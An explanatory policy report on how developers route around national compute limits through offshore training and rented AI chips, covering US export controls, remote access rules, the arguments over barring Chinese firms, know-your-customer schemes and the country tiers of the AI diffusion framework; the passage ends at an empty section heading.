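# Offshore Training and Rented Chips as Ways Around National Compute Limits

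## How a compute limit works, and why renting a chip differs from buying one

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, which data centers house by the thousand. One American company, Nvidia, dominates the market for these chips. Governments can control chips more easily than software or ideas because chips are physical goods that someone has to ship, install and power.

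A government acting alone can limit compute in two ways. It can cap the training that developers carry out on its own territory, for example by forbidding runs above a certain size, or it can control chip exports so that developers in another country cannot get the chips. Both are unilateral compute limits, and developers can try to avoid either one by doing the work in a country where the limit does not apply. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves to another jurisdiction instead of stopping. If a cap catches ten planned training runs and three of them go ahead abroad, leakage is 30 percent.

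### Why a large training run needs many chips

To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its internal numbers, over and over, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that it takes:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the rate in the manufacturer's specification. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and it stays below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

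Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Its peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes as its yardstick. Suppose that the chip runs at 40 percent of that, a round number for illustration. In a year one H100 then gets through about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would keep it busy for some 4,000 years. Sixteen thousand H100s would finish in three months. (With 16-bit numbers the peak speed halves and the times double.)

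The formula adds up the chips, which only works if the links between them are fast. During training, each chip handles a slice of the data or the model, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has looked for a way to use this dependence on fast links. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) asked for comments on products in which up to, say, 256 AI chips could work together normally but exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. Such a product could still train small and medium models, and BIS was willing to consider exempting it from the controls.

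Engineers can partly compensate for slow links between chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, cite reports that the Chinese firm DeepSeek worked with a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek compensated by improving how its software divided the work among the chips.

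### Adding up different chips

US export rules score a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b, where MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations. For the H100, 2 × MAC_TOPS is 1,979 and b is 8, so the TPP is about 15,800. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't change a chip's score. If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score counts.

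Analysts comparing whole fleets tend to use H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so Nvidia's later GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. Both measures are on-paper figures that leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ a lot in what they can train.

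By this count, OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It owned virtually none of them. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, the cloud company CoreWeave and others, reportedly mostly on long contracts, and Epoch AI describes a similar pattern at Anthropic. Renting is therefore not in itself a sign of evasion, since two of the leading American developers get nearly all their compute that way. Anyone enforcing a law against renting to prohibited customers has to distinguish them from legitimate ones.

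### Where a law can take hold

There are four places to attach a rule: the chip, the data center, the customer and the customer's parent company.

A rule on the chip is the easiest to write. Chips above a certain TPP need a license for export to certain countries, and the exporter can read the TPP off a specification sheet. But this kind of rule applies only when the chip is shipped. A rule on the data center also covers how the operator uses the chip once it is installed. If the rule depends on who the user is, the operator has to identify the user through a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

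A firm registered in Singapore may belong to a group in Beijing, and a rule based only on the customer's own address will miss this. A headquarters test closes that gap because it depends on where the ultimate parent is based, but it requires information that a seller may not have. When BIS adopted such a test in 2023, it asked for comments on whether companies could get the facts they would need to apply it. In the same notice, it asked cloud providers how they would identify a customer who was developing a large AI model, apparently because it did not yet know.

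### The American chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first of these controls, which covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and items for supercomputers in China. It required a license to send China a chip that met two conditions: a TPP of at least 4,800 and links capable of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, met both. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower links. The October 2023 rule dropped the condition on link speed. From November 17 of that year, it covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and enough performance per square millimeter. BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries from which it feared chips might be diverted. It applied the headquarters test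 worldwide, so a sale in any country needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. License applications for those buyers faced a presumption of denial.

How much this holds back a restricted developer depends on US export rules, which change. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers, which reduced the gap to 3.54 times. A developer who can rent the newest chips abroad can avoid the gap in either case.

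### Why a rental was not an export

US export law developed around things that cross borders. In 2008, a company asked BIS whether the rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that providing computational capacity is a service outside the rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The customer sends in data and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

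There were exceptions. A provider who sent the customer controlled software or technical manuals had exported them. An American provider who knew that the service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work needed a license even if nothing was exported.

When BIS wrote the 2009 letter, a license exception for computers already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even over a network. BIS decided that this bar did not apply to a cloud in which jobs move among many machines and nobody can tell which user is on which. That reasoning fits a shared pool much better than a case where one customer has a whole AI cluster for two years and everyone involved knows which machines it is using.

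The position nevertheless remained in place. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied it to software, concluding that a foreign customer who runs a program on an American server without downloading it has not received an export.

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 took effect with these opinions already in place. Suppose a company in Malaysia, with no Chinese parent, buys H100s. The shipment is an export, and BIS can require a license for it. The company then rents the chips to a developer in Beijing. The chips stay in Malaysia, so there is no second export to license. If the developer's own Malaysian subsidiary had bought the same chips, the headquarters test would have applied, because the law depended mostly on who owned the chips rather than who used them.

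Lawyers who follow the subject largely agree with this reading. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states flatly that US controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have needed a license. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) is slightly more guarded. It says that the controls "generally" did not prevent remote use by countries such as China, and that the old opinions answered specific questions from individual providers and were not a full set of rules.

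Since November 19, 2026, the remote access rule has required licenses for data centers that serve firms based in D:5 countries at scale. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access further into line with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of the technology. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals, and the firm calls those assertions contestable.

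### Building, leasing, renting by the hour

A developer that runs into a compute limit can build abroad. It buys chips, directly or through a subsidiary, and installs them in a host country, meaning a country whose data centers serve developers based elsewhere. This gets around a cap on training at home if the cap does not apply abroad. A Chinese developer cannot legally get around American chip controls this way, because the headquarters test applies to the buyer wherever it operates.

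Leasing a dedicated cluster avoids that difficulty. Another company buys the chips and reserves a whole installation for one customer, often for years. This is nearly as good as ownership for training, since the customer has all the machines at once, with fast links between them. It is also fairly conspicuous, because a deal for thousands of chips leaves records and the owner knows who signed the contract, though perhaps not whom the signatory is acting for.

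A customer who rents by the hour takes chips from a shared pool and returns them afterwards. The provider may know very little about what the customer does with them. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a cloud provider could not see what application its customer was running. Epoch AI puts one-year rentals of an H100 at about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s through 2024. The run of 10^26 FLOP worked out above needs about 35 million chip-hours, which would cost about $70 million at $2 an hour. That is modest by the industry's standards, and the developer never buys a chip. The difficulty is finding 16,000 linked chips free for three months in a pool that other customers are also using.

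The type of rental also varies. A customer may rent bare machines and run its own training software on them, or it may use a managed platform on which the provider handles much of the setup. A carelessly drafted law can miss one of these. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. IAPS objects that the Senate's version covers only the rental of bare machines, although the same customer could train the same model on a managed platform.

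Smuggling is a separate, illegal channel. Smugglers move the chip itself into the restricted country without the required license, and after that neither the seller nor the regulator can control it. A rented chip stays in a known building, and its owner can cut off the customer's access. An estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought into China is therefore no guide to how many chips Chinese firms rent.

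### Overhangs

A limit on training leaves existing chips in place, so it can create a compute overhang. This is compute that exists but that developers do not yet use for training at full scale, so capability could jump once they do. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, at the same 40 percent utilization, could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 hours. In practice they could not all be used for a single run, and many of them are already running models for users. But if a law held every run to 10^26 FLOP while companies kept buying chips to serve users, the gap between the training they did and the training they could do would grow.

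A regional overhang is the same thing confined to one country or region, because a limit applies there but not elsewhere, or elsewhere but not there. A country with a cap might accumulate chips that nobody may use for a large training run. Or chips might accumulate in a host country outside the limit, where foreign developers rent them for smaller jobs. In either case, a chip used to answer users' questions still counts toward the overhang if its owner could switch it to training.

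## The arguments for and against barring Chinese firms from rented chips

For four years after the first chip controls, Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. Few people in the debate want to ban such rentals outright. The debate is mostly about whether to keep, loosen or extend the license requirement that the remote access rule now imposes on large deals.

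*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gathered most of the arguments on both sides six months before the rule came out. Tan expected Washington would need some restriction on cloud access if it continued trying to keep frontier AI from China, but thought a premature or overbroad one could do more harm than good.

### Forbidding the sale and allowing the use

The simplest argument for a bar is that it made no sense to restrict chip exports but not rentals. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over rentals. In his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), McCormick argues that possession and remote access should face "equivalent scrutiny" when national security is at risk. Wyden adds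 that foreign countries should not be able to get around an export ban just by reaching a server over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the bill in the House, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. Tan reports that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has similarly warned that Chinese-aligned entities are exploiting the gap to reach sensitive technology.

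Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made the same case to Senate leaders in a letter that people from three other organizations also signed. Their main example is Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Tencent is not allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, but it secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. They also cite iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions for human rights violations, which gained access to banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

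This argument is hard to answer if the controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from training on the best chips, but the controls also have other purposes. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require chips on hand, so a ban on sales still hinders those uses even while Chinese firms can rent chips. Remote chips work just as well for training a model or analyzing intelligence.

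Washington could also make its policy more consistent by allowing more chip sales to China, and it has partly done so. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS has since January 2026 considered licenses for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial, and the government takes a 25 percent fee on the sales. The new policy only covers chips up to a TPP of 21,000. A Blackwell chip worth 2.5 H100s has a TPP of nearly 40,000, so the policy is still inconsistent for the chips that Tencent rents.

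The new rule also treats rental and sale differently, so supporters of the bill still have reason to ask for more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because the agency considers them less of a threat. The new license requirement also concerns data centers overseas. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent inside the United States, where BIS has few tools because a sale to a company operating there is not an export.

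### Helping rivals catch up

A shortage of chips appears to hold Chinese developers back. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes a vice president of Tencent's cloud unit as saying that limited cards and computing resources were the company's most severe problem in developing AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes, compared with 72 percent in the United States. With so little compute at home, a Chinese developer gains a lot from a large rental.

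Supporters of a ban worry about the Chinese military as well as competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to a review of thousands of AI-related contracts from the Chinese army, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. This makes it hard to tell harmless commercial customers from military ones. The review doesn't show that those suppliers used rented American chips, or that their products needed a frontier model.

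Opponents reply that individual rentals are too small to matter much. Tan's example is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That is enough to adapt an existing frontier model, but in Tan's view orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. However, a rough calculation suggests that even INF Tech's cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight months, assuming each chip equals 2.5 H100s and runs at 40 percent utilization. The opponents' argument is weaker still for Tencent, whose 15,000 chips could finish the same run in under six weeks.

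The commercial argument for a ban is that Chinese companies will use rented American chips to match American models, perhaps more cheaply, and then take American companies' customers. A ban on renting would only partly prevent this. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) points out that American infrastructure already delivers Chinese models to users around the world. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes resources to help customers do the same.

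In these cases the company using the chips is often American, so a rule about Chinese customers doesn't apply to it. Bresnick and co-authors support the new rule and expect it to help American developers widen their lead. But they see a contradiction in trying to spread American chips everywhere while also trying to make American models win, because more data centers mean more places to run DeepSeek. Anyone who favors a bar mainly to protect American AI companies' sales has to explain how it would address this.

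### Bargaining power and the cutoff that works only once

The United States can also use export licenses to bargain with China. Tan describes how the Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earths, the minerals used in strong magnets, partly by suspending export rules it had just expanded. But a license to buy an H200 is worth less to Beijing if Chinese companies can rent a better chip in Malaysia. Supporters of a bar argue that it would make these licenses more valuable, particularly for chips slightly better than China's own. On this view, the legal power to restrict rentals would help in negotiations even if BIS never used it.

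Beijing has other reasons not to want American chips. It has pushed Chinese companies to adopt domestic ones, responded coolly to the offer of the H200 and reportedly considered its own limits on chip imports. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying of the company's position in China that "we have now dropped to zero." If that drop comes mostly from Beijing's wish for self-reliance, shutting off rentals will not make the licenses much more attractive.

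Opponents of a bar argue that renting gives the United States leverage, because a provider can cut off a rented chip but not a bought one. They say the United States could let Chinese firms grow dependent on renting, then disconnect them if Chinese AI became more threatening. Tan reports the further argument that Washington can cut off access "only once" and would waste that chance by acting early for a small gain.

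This is wrong as a matter of law, because BIS can suspend a license requirement, bring it back, or grant some applications and refuse others. The rules that Washington suspended in its deal over rare earths were already in force in 2025, and Washington still got something in return. With the H200, the government also imposed a control and later relaxed it for a price.

The surprise, however, may well work only once. A developer that has lost one cluster will be reluctant to depend on another, and will put more money into Chinese chips and the software for them. The resulting loss of American leverage could outlast the rule. But Beijing's policies are already putting pressure on that dependence, so the leverage may also shrink over time if the United States doesn't use it.

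Waiting has another drawback. A provider can take back rented chips, unlike chips that have been sold, but this only limits future use. It cannot take back a model that a customer has already trained on them. A cutoff in 2028 would stop that year's training runs, but Chinese developers would keep everything they learned from earlier ones. It would be most useful against a company that needs rented chips every day to serve its users, and least useful against one that has just downloaded a finished model.

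With the remote access rule, Washington has now at least partly barred Chinese firms from renting chips. It can still loosen the restriction by granting licenses, and BIS is taking comments on the rule for 60 days.

### Keeping customers on American technology

Nvidia objects that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. The tie is largely software, because developers write their training code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite and retest much of it to use another company's chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

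Epoch AI's account of how Huawei might improve partly supports Nvidia's argument. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies use it heavily and expose its faults. If export controls move more Chinese work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei will get similar feedback. Chinese developers may also be more willing than Western ones to tell a chipmaker how their models work. For now, Huawei's software is years behind, and Chinese labs use Nvidia chips when they can get them. With Nvidia's sales inside China near zero, rentals are one of the main legal ways to keep those labs writing software for CUDA.

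Supporters of a bar answer that using American chips doesn't make Chinese companies loyal to them. They argue that these companies will use American compute to close the gap for as long as they need it, then switch to Chinese chips when Beijing tells them to. Both sides could be right about the same company in different years, since a developer can depend on CUDA today and still plan to leave it. Beijing's push for domestic chips suggests that many developers will have to.

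Rentals also earn money. Tencent's deal is worth $1.2 billion, and according to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the coming capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Barring Chinese firms would probably cost the operators more than it would cost Nvidia. A memory shortage limits how many chips Nvidia can make, so it could likely sell the same chips elsewhere, but an operator that has built a data center for one Chinese customer may have trouble filling it again.

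### What American agencies can see

Renting chips to Chinese firms might also let the United States observe their AI work. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, though they have the technical means to do so. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. A Chinese laboratory that trains on an American company's machines is therefore easier to watch than one that trains in Inner Mongolia.

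The argument that rentals give American agencies intelligence is weakest outside the United States, where most of the known renting happens. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. Datasection, one of the providers, is also not American. How much American agencies learn from rentals is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against how much the rentals help Chinese firms.

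ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* replies more directly that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without some kind of customer check. On that view, leaving the market unregulated wastes most of the intelligence it could provide. A licensing system at least requires a record of who the customer is. But refusing a license ends whatever visibility the government had, so the argument that rentals provide intelligence counts much more against a blanket ban than against licensing.

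### Whether host countries would turn to Huawei

A bar requires data center operators abroad to identify their customers and turn some away. Tan reports the fear that these operators will find this burdensome enough to buy Chinese chips instead, and that their countries will then drift toward Chinese technical standards and data rules.

There are signs of foreign interest in Huawei's chips. Malaysia is leaning toward Huawei for a $494 million project to keep national data under its own control, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). This would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Huawei is also exploring Egypt as a market, The Straits Times'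 *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports, and has similar plans for Latin America, according to Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

None of this is yet a response to the bar on rentals. The Malaysian reports date from September 2026, ten weeks before the remote access rule, and Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, found no announced decision and no clear number of chips. Malaysia could want Chinese chips for government data and American chips for everything else. BIS has also tried to discourage such purchases, warning companies in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips risks violating American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

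The larger obstacle is that Huawei doesn't have many chips to sell. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the year's output of both companies, counting the chips and then converting them to H100-equivalents:

| Estimated output in 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent at the most favorable end of Epoch AI's range. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips use Chinese-made memory. If Huawei had no other source, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's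 through 2028. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI's rough estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, well below what Nvidia makes now.

Chinese buyers want those chips too. Bresnick and co-authors write that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers overseas. An Ascend chip that Huawei ships to Malaysia is one fewer for a laboratory in Beijing. If the Malaysian operator then rents it to a Chinese developer, the total supply available to Chinese developers is the same as if the chip had stayed in China.

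Huawei could, however, supply a single contract such as Malaysia's, and might think the publicity worth having fewer chips to sell in China. If Malaysia spent its whole $494 million on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for one of Huawei's newer models, it would get about 25,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C, the model Malaysia is considering, performs 60 percent as well as an H100. The order would therefore equal about 15,000 H100s, less than half the computing power Tencent rents from Datasection.

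Huawei also compares better for some uses. When a model answers users' questions, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI finds that Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar. That might satisfy a government that wants to run a modest model for its own offices. So Huawei can plausibly win some prominent government projects in the next few years, but it cannot replace American chips across Southeast Asia. Tan's concern about standards rests on Huawei winning such projects, and Huawei's low output does less to answer that concern than to rule out wholesale replacement.

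### Retaliation over rare earths

China has retaliated against export controls before. In 2025 the United States extended its controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and China's Ministry of Commerce responded with broad limits on rare earth exports. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China could restrict exports again, since it makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs. But large American tariffs also helped provoke the 2025 limits, as Tan notes, so the episode doesn't show how Beijing would react to a chip rule alone.

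The Foreign Ministry quickly called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned rare earths in these statements.

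American officials take the risk of Chinese retaliation seriously. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Department may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Supporters of a bar can best reply that this reasoning would rule out almost any export control. The risk still matters for timing, because the United States can bear a cutoff of magnets more easily once it has other suppliers.

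### The facts in dispute

People would probably disagree less about a bar if they knew how much compute Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. A bar would risk retaliation for little benefit if Chinese firms rent a tenth as much compute as was smuggled, but if they rent a similar amount, allowing the rentals would undo much of what the chip controls achieve.

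How the chips are used matters as much as how many there are. Tan believes Alibaba and ByteDance have relied mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. If so, the argument about catching up is strong. If most rented chips are instead used to adapt existing models or serve users abroad, the case for a bar rests more on consistency and bargaining, and the revenue and the ties to CUDA weigh more heavily against it.

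Both sides also make assumptions about the host countries. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The threat will work if Malaysia or Indonesia needs American chips more than it needs Chinese customers. Huawei's low output suggests both countries do need the American chips, but a government may resent the pressure enough to resist it anyway.

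Another argument against a bar is that it would be hard to enforce. A Chinese developer can rent through a shell company, hide its location, or split a training job among several data centers so that no single provider sees its full size. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments. If careful providers obeyed the bar and careless ones took over their customers, the United States would lose the revenue and any intelligence it gained from the rentals, and the training would continue.

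## The argument for customer checks and country quotas

Some people who worry about Chinese access to American chips would still keep rentals legal in general, but require providers to identify their customers and refuse only the dangerous ones. A stricter version of this policy also caps how many chips each country can receive, so that a country with weak supervision never holds enough of them to train a frontier model. The US government proposed customer checks for cloud providers in January 2024 and published country quotas a year later, but it never enforced the quotas and apparently never finalized the customer checks.

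### How a check on customers would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme modeled on banking, where firms must verify their clients' identities and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim argue that providers know how much compute each customer uses, so a control on rentals, unlike one on chip sales, can apply to only the heaviest users. They oppose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access, partly because American providers would lose market share.

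The scheme starts with a compute threshold, measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have crossed the threshold at the time. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review it regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute.

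A provider can apply such a threshold without looking at the customer's code or data. It bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it supplied, so it can convert chip-hours into FLOP if it assumes a utilization rate. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization but only 14 million at the chip's peak speed, so a regulator would have to specify which rate to use.

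Customers often don't know in advance how much compute they will use. The provider would therefore keep a running total, flag the account at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and end access for anyone who reached it without passing the check. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much. Anyone who wants thousands of linked chips also has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff first. But a developer runs many experiments before the final training run, so its total use may be two to four times what the finished model took. Some customers would therefore cross the threshold without training any single model that used that much compute.

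For customers above the threshold, the provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it, directly or through other companies. It records each one's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and checks what it can against official registries. It asks what the compute is for and, if the customer plans to rent the chips out again, who will use them. The check continues after the contract is signed. If a customer said it would only serve users and its chips start to show the usage pattern of a training run, the provider has to reassess it.

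The provider keeps records of the customers it served above the threshold and of those it turned away. It also reports any customer that fits a high-risk profile set by the government. Grounds for a report could include a place on a sanctions list, directors with ties to research institutions in a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, unexplained funding, or a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. The last of these has little to do with China and would warn the government that somebody, possibly an American company, was about to attempt an unusually large model.

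Egan and Heim propose only narrow grounds for refusing customers outright. They would require a provider to get a license before supplying above-threshold compute to a company on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organizations that need licenses for American goods. They would not extend this requirement to other Chinese companies, preferring to gather information first and add restrictions where they find a danger. A provider would therefore need a license to serve iFlytek, which is on the list, but a Chinese developer outside the list could keep renting with the government's knowledge. That will not satisfy Senator McCormick and others who want rentals treated like sales, since the chip controls cover every company based in China, listed or not.

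The cost is harder to predict. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, which is a reason to hesitate before copying those rules. But banks have to check millions of ordinary customers, while under a compute threshold a few large providers would check a few large developers. Microsoft, one of those providers, had called for a scheme of this kind.

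### The orders of 2021 and 2023 and the proposal of 2024

The American government first took up customer checks for cloud providers because foreign hackers were renting American servers. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, directed the Commerce Secretary to propose know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the industry's term for renting out raw computing capacity. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended this effort to AI by calling for reports on foreign customers who train large models on American infrastructure.

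Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule on January 29, 2024. The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts. American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers would have to have a written program for identifying customers. Commerce could restrict or prohibit access for certain foreign persons or for people in certain foreign jurisdictions. Providers and resellers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

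A provider could not have avoided the reports by choosing not to look. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty applied whenever the provider had "knowledge" of such training, which included awareness that it was highly probable. Commerce could infer that awareness from willful blindness.

The duty to identify customers was much broader than the one Egan and Heim had in mind, because it had no compute threshold. A foreign business renting a single server would have had to be identified, just like a developer renting ten thousand chips. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes it as a general duty to verify foreign customers. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*,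 call the definition of covered services "expansive." The definition included proxy services, domain name resolution and the networks that deliver web content.

The proposal was too narrow to cover many of the rentals that worry Washington most. It applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers, while much of the known renting by Chinese firms goes through foreign companies that bought their own Nvidia chips. Datasection, the Japanese company that supplies Tencent, would have been covered only if it was reselling an American provider's service.

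Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, and does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. By then the proposal had lost part of its legal basis. Trump had revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce could still require identification under the 2021 order, but it would probably need a new legal basis to require reports on AI training. The due-diligence duties that some data centers now have come from the November 2026 remote access rule, not from this proposal.

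### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out its plan to ration chips by country in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published a week before Biden left office. The framework required a license to send an advanced AI chip to any country, but made exceptions for most buyers. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips away from particular countries. The framework focused on large clusters anywhere, since only they can train the most advanced models. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Apart from concerns about China, BIS also argued that if the largest clusters and strongest models spread in stages, governments would have time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards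 before the next country got it.

Lawyers soon called the three groups of countries tiers, though BIS did not use the word. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. A company based in one of these countries could receive chips there without a license once it had signed a certification. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, including China, and nothing changed for them.

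Every other country was in Tier 2, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, India, Israel, Switzerland, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. BIS would presume approval for a Tier 2 country until its quota ran out, and then refuse. The headquarters test also applied, so a Malaysian company building a data center in Japan could not use the Tier 1 exception.

### One country's quota in H100s

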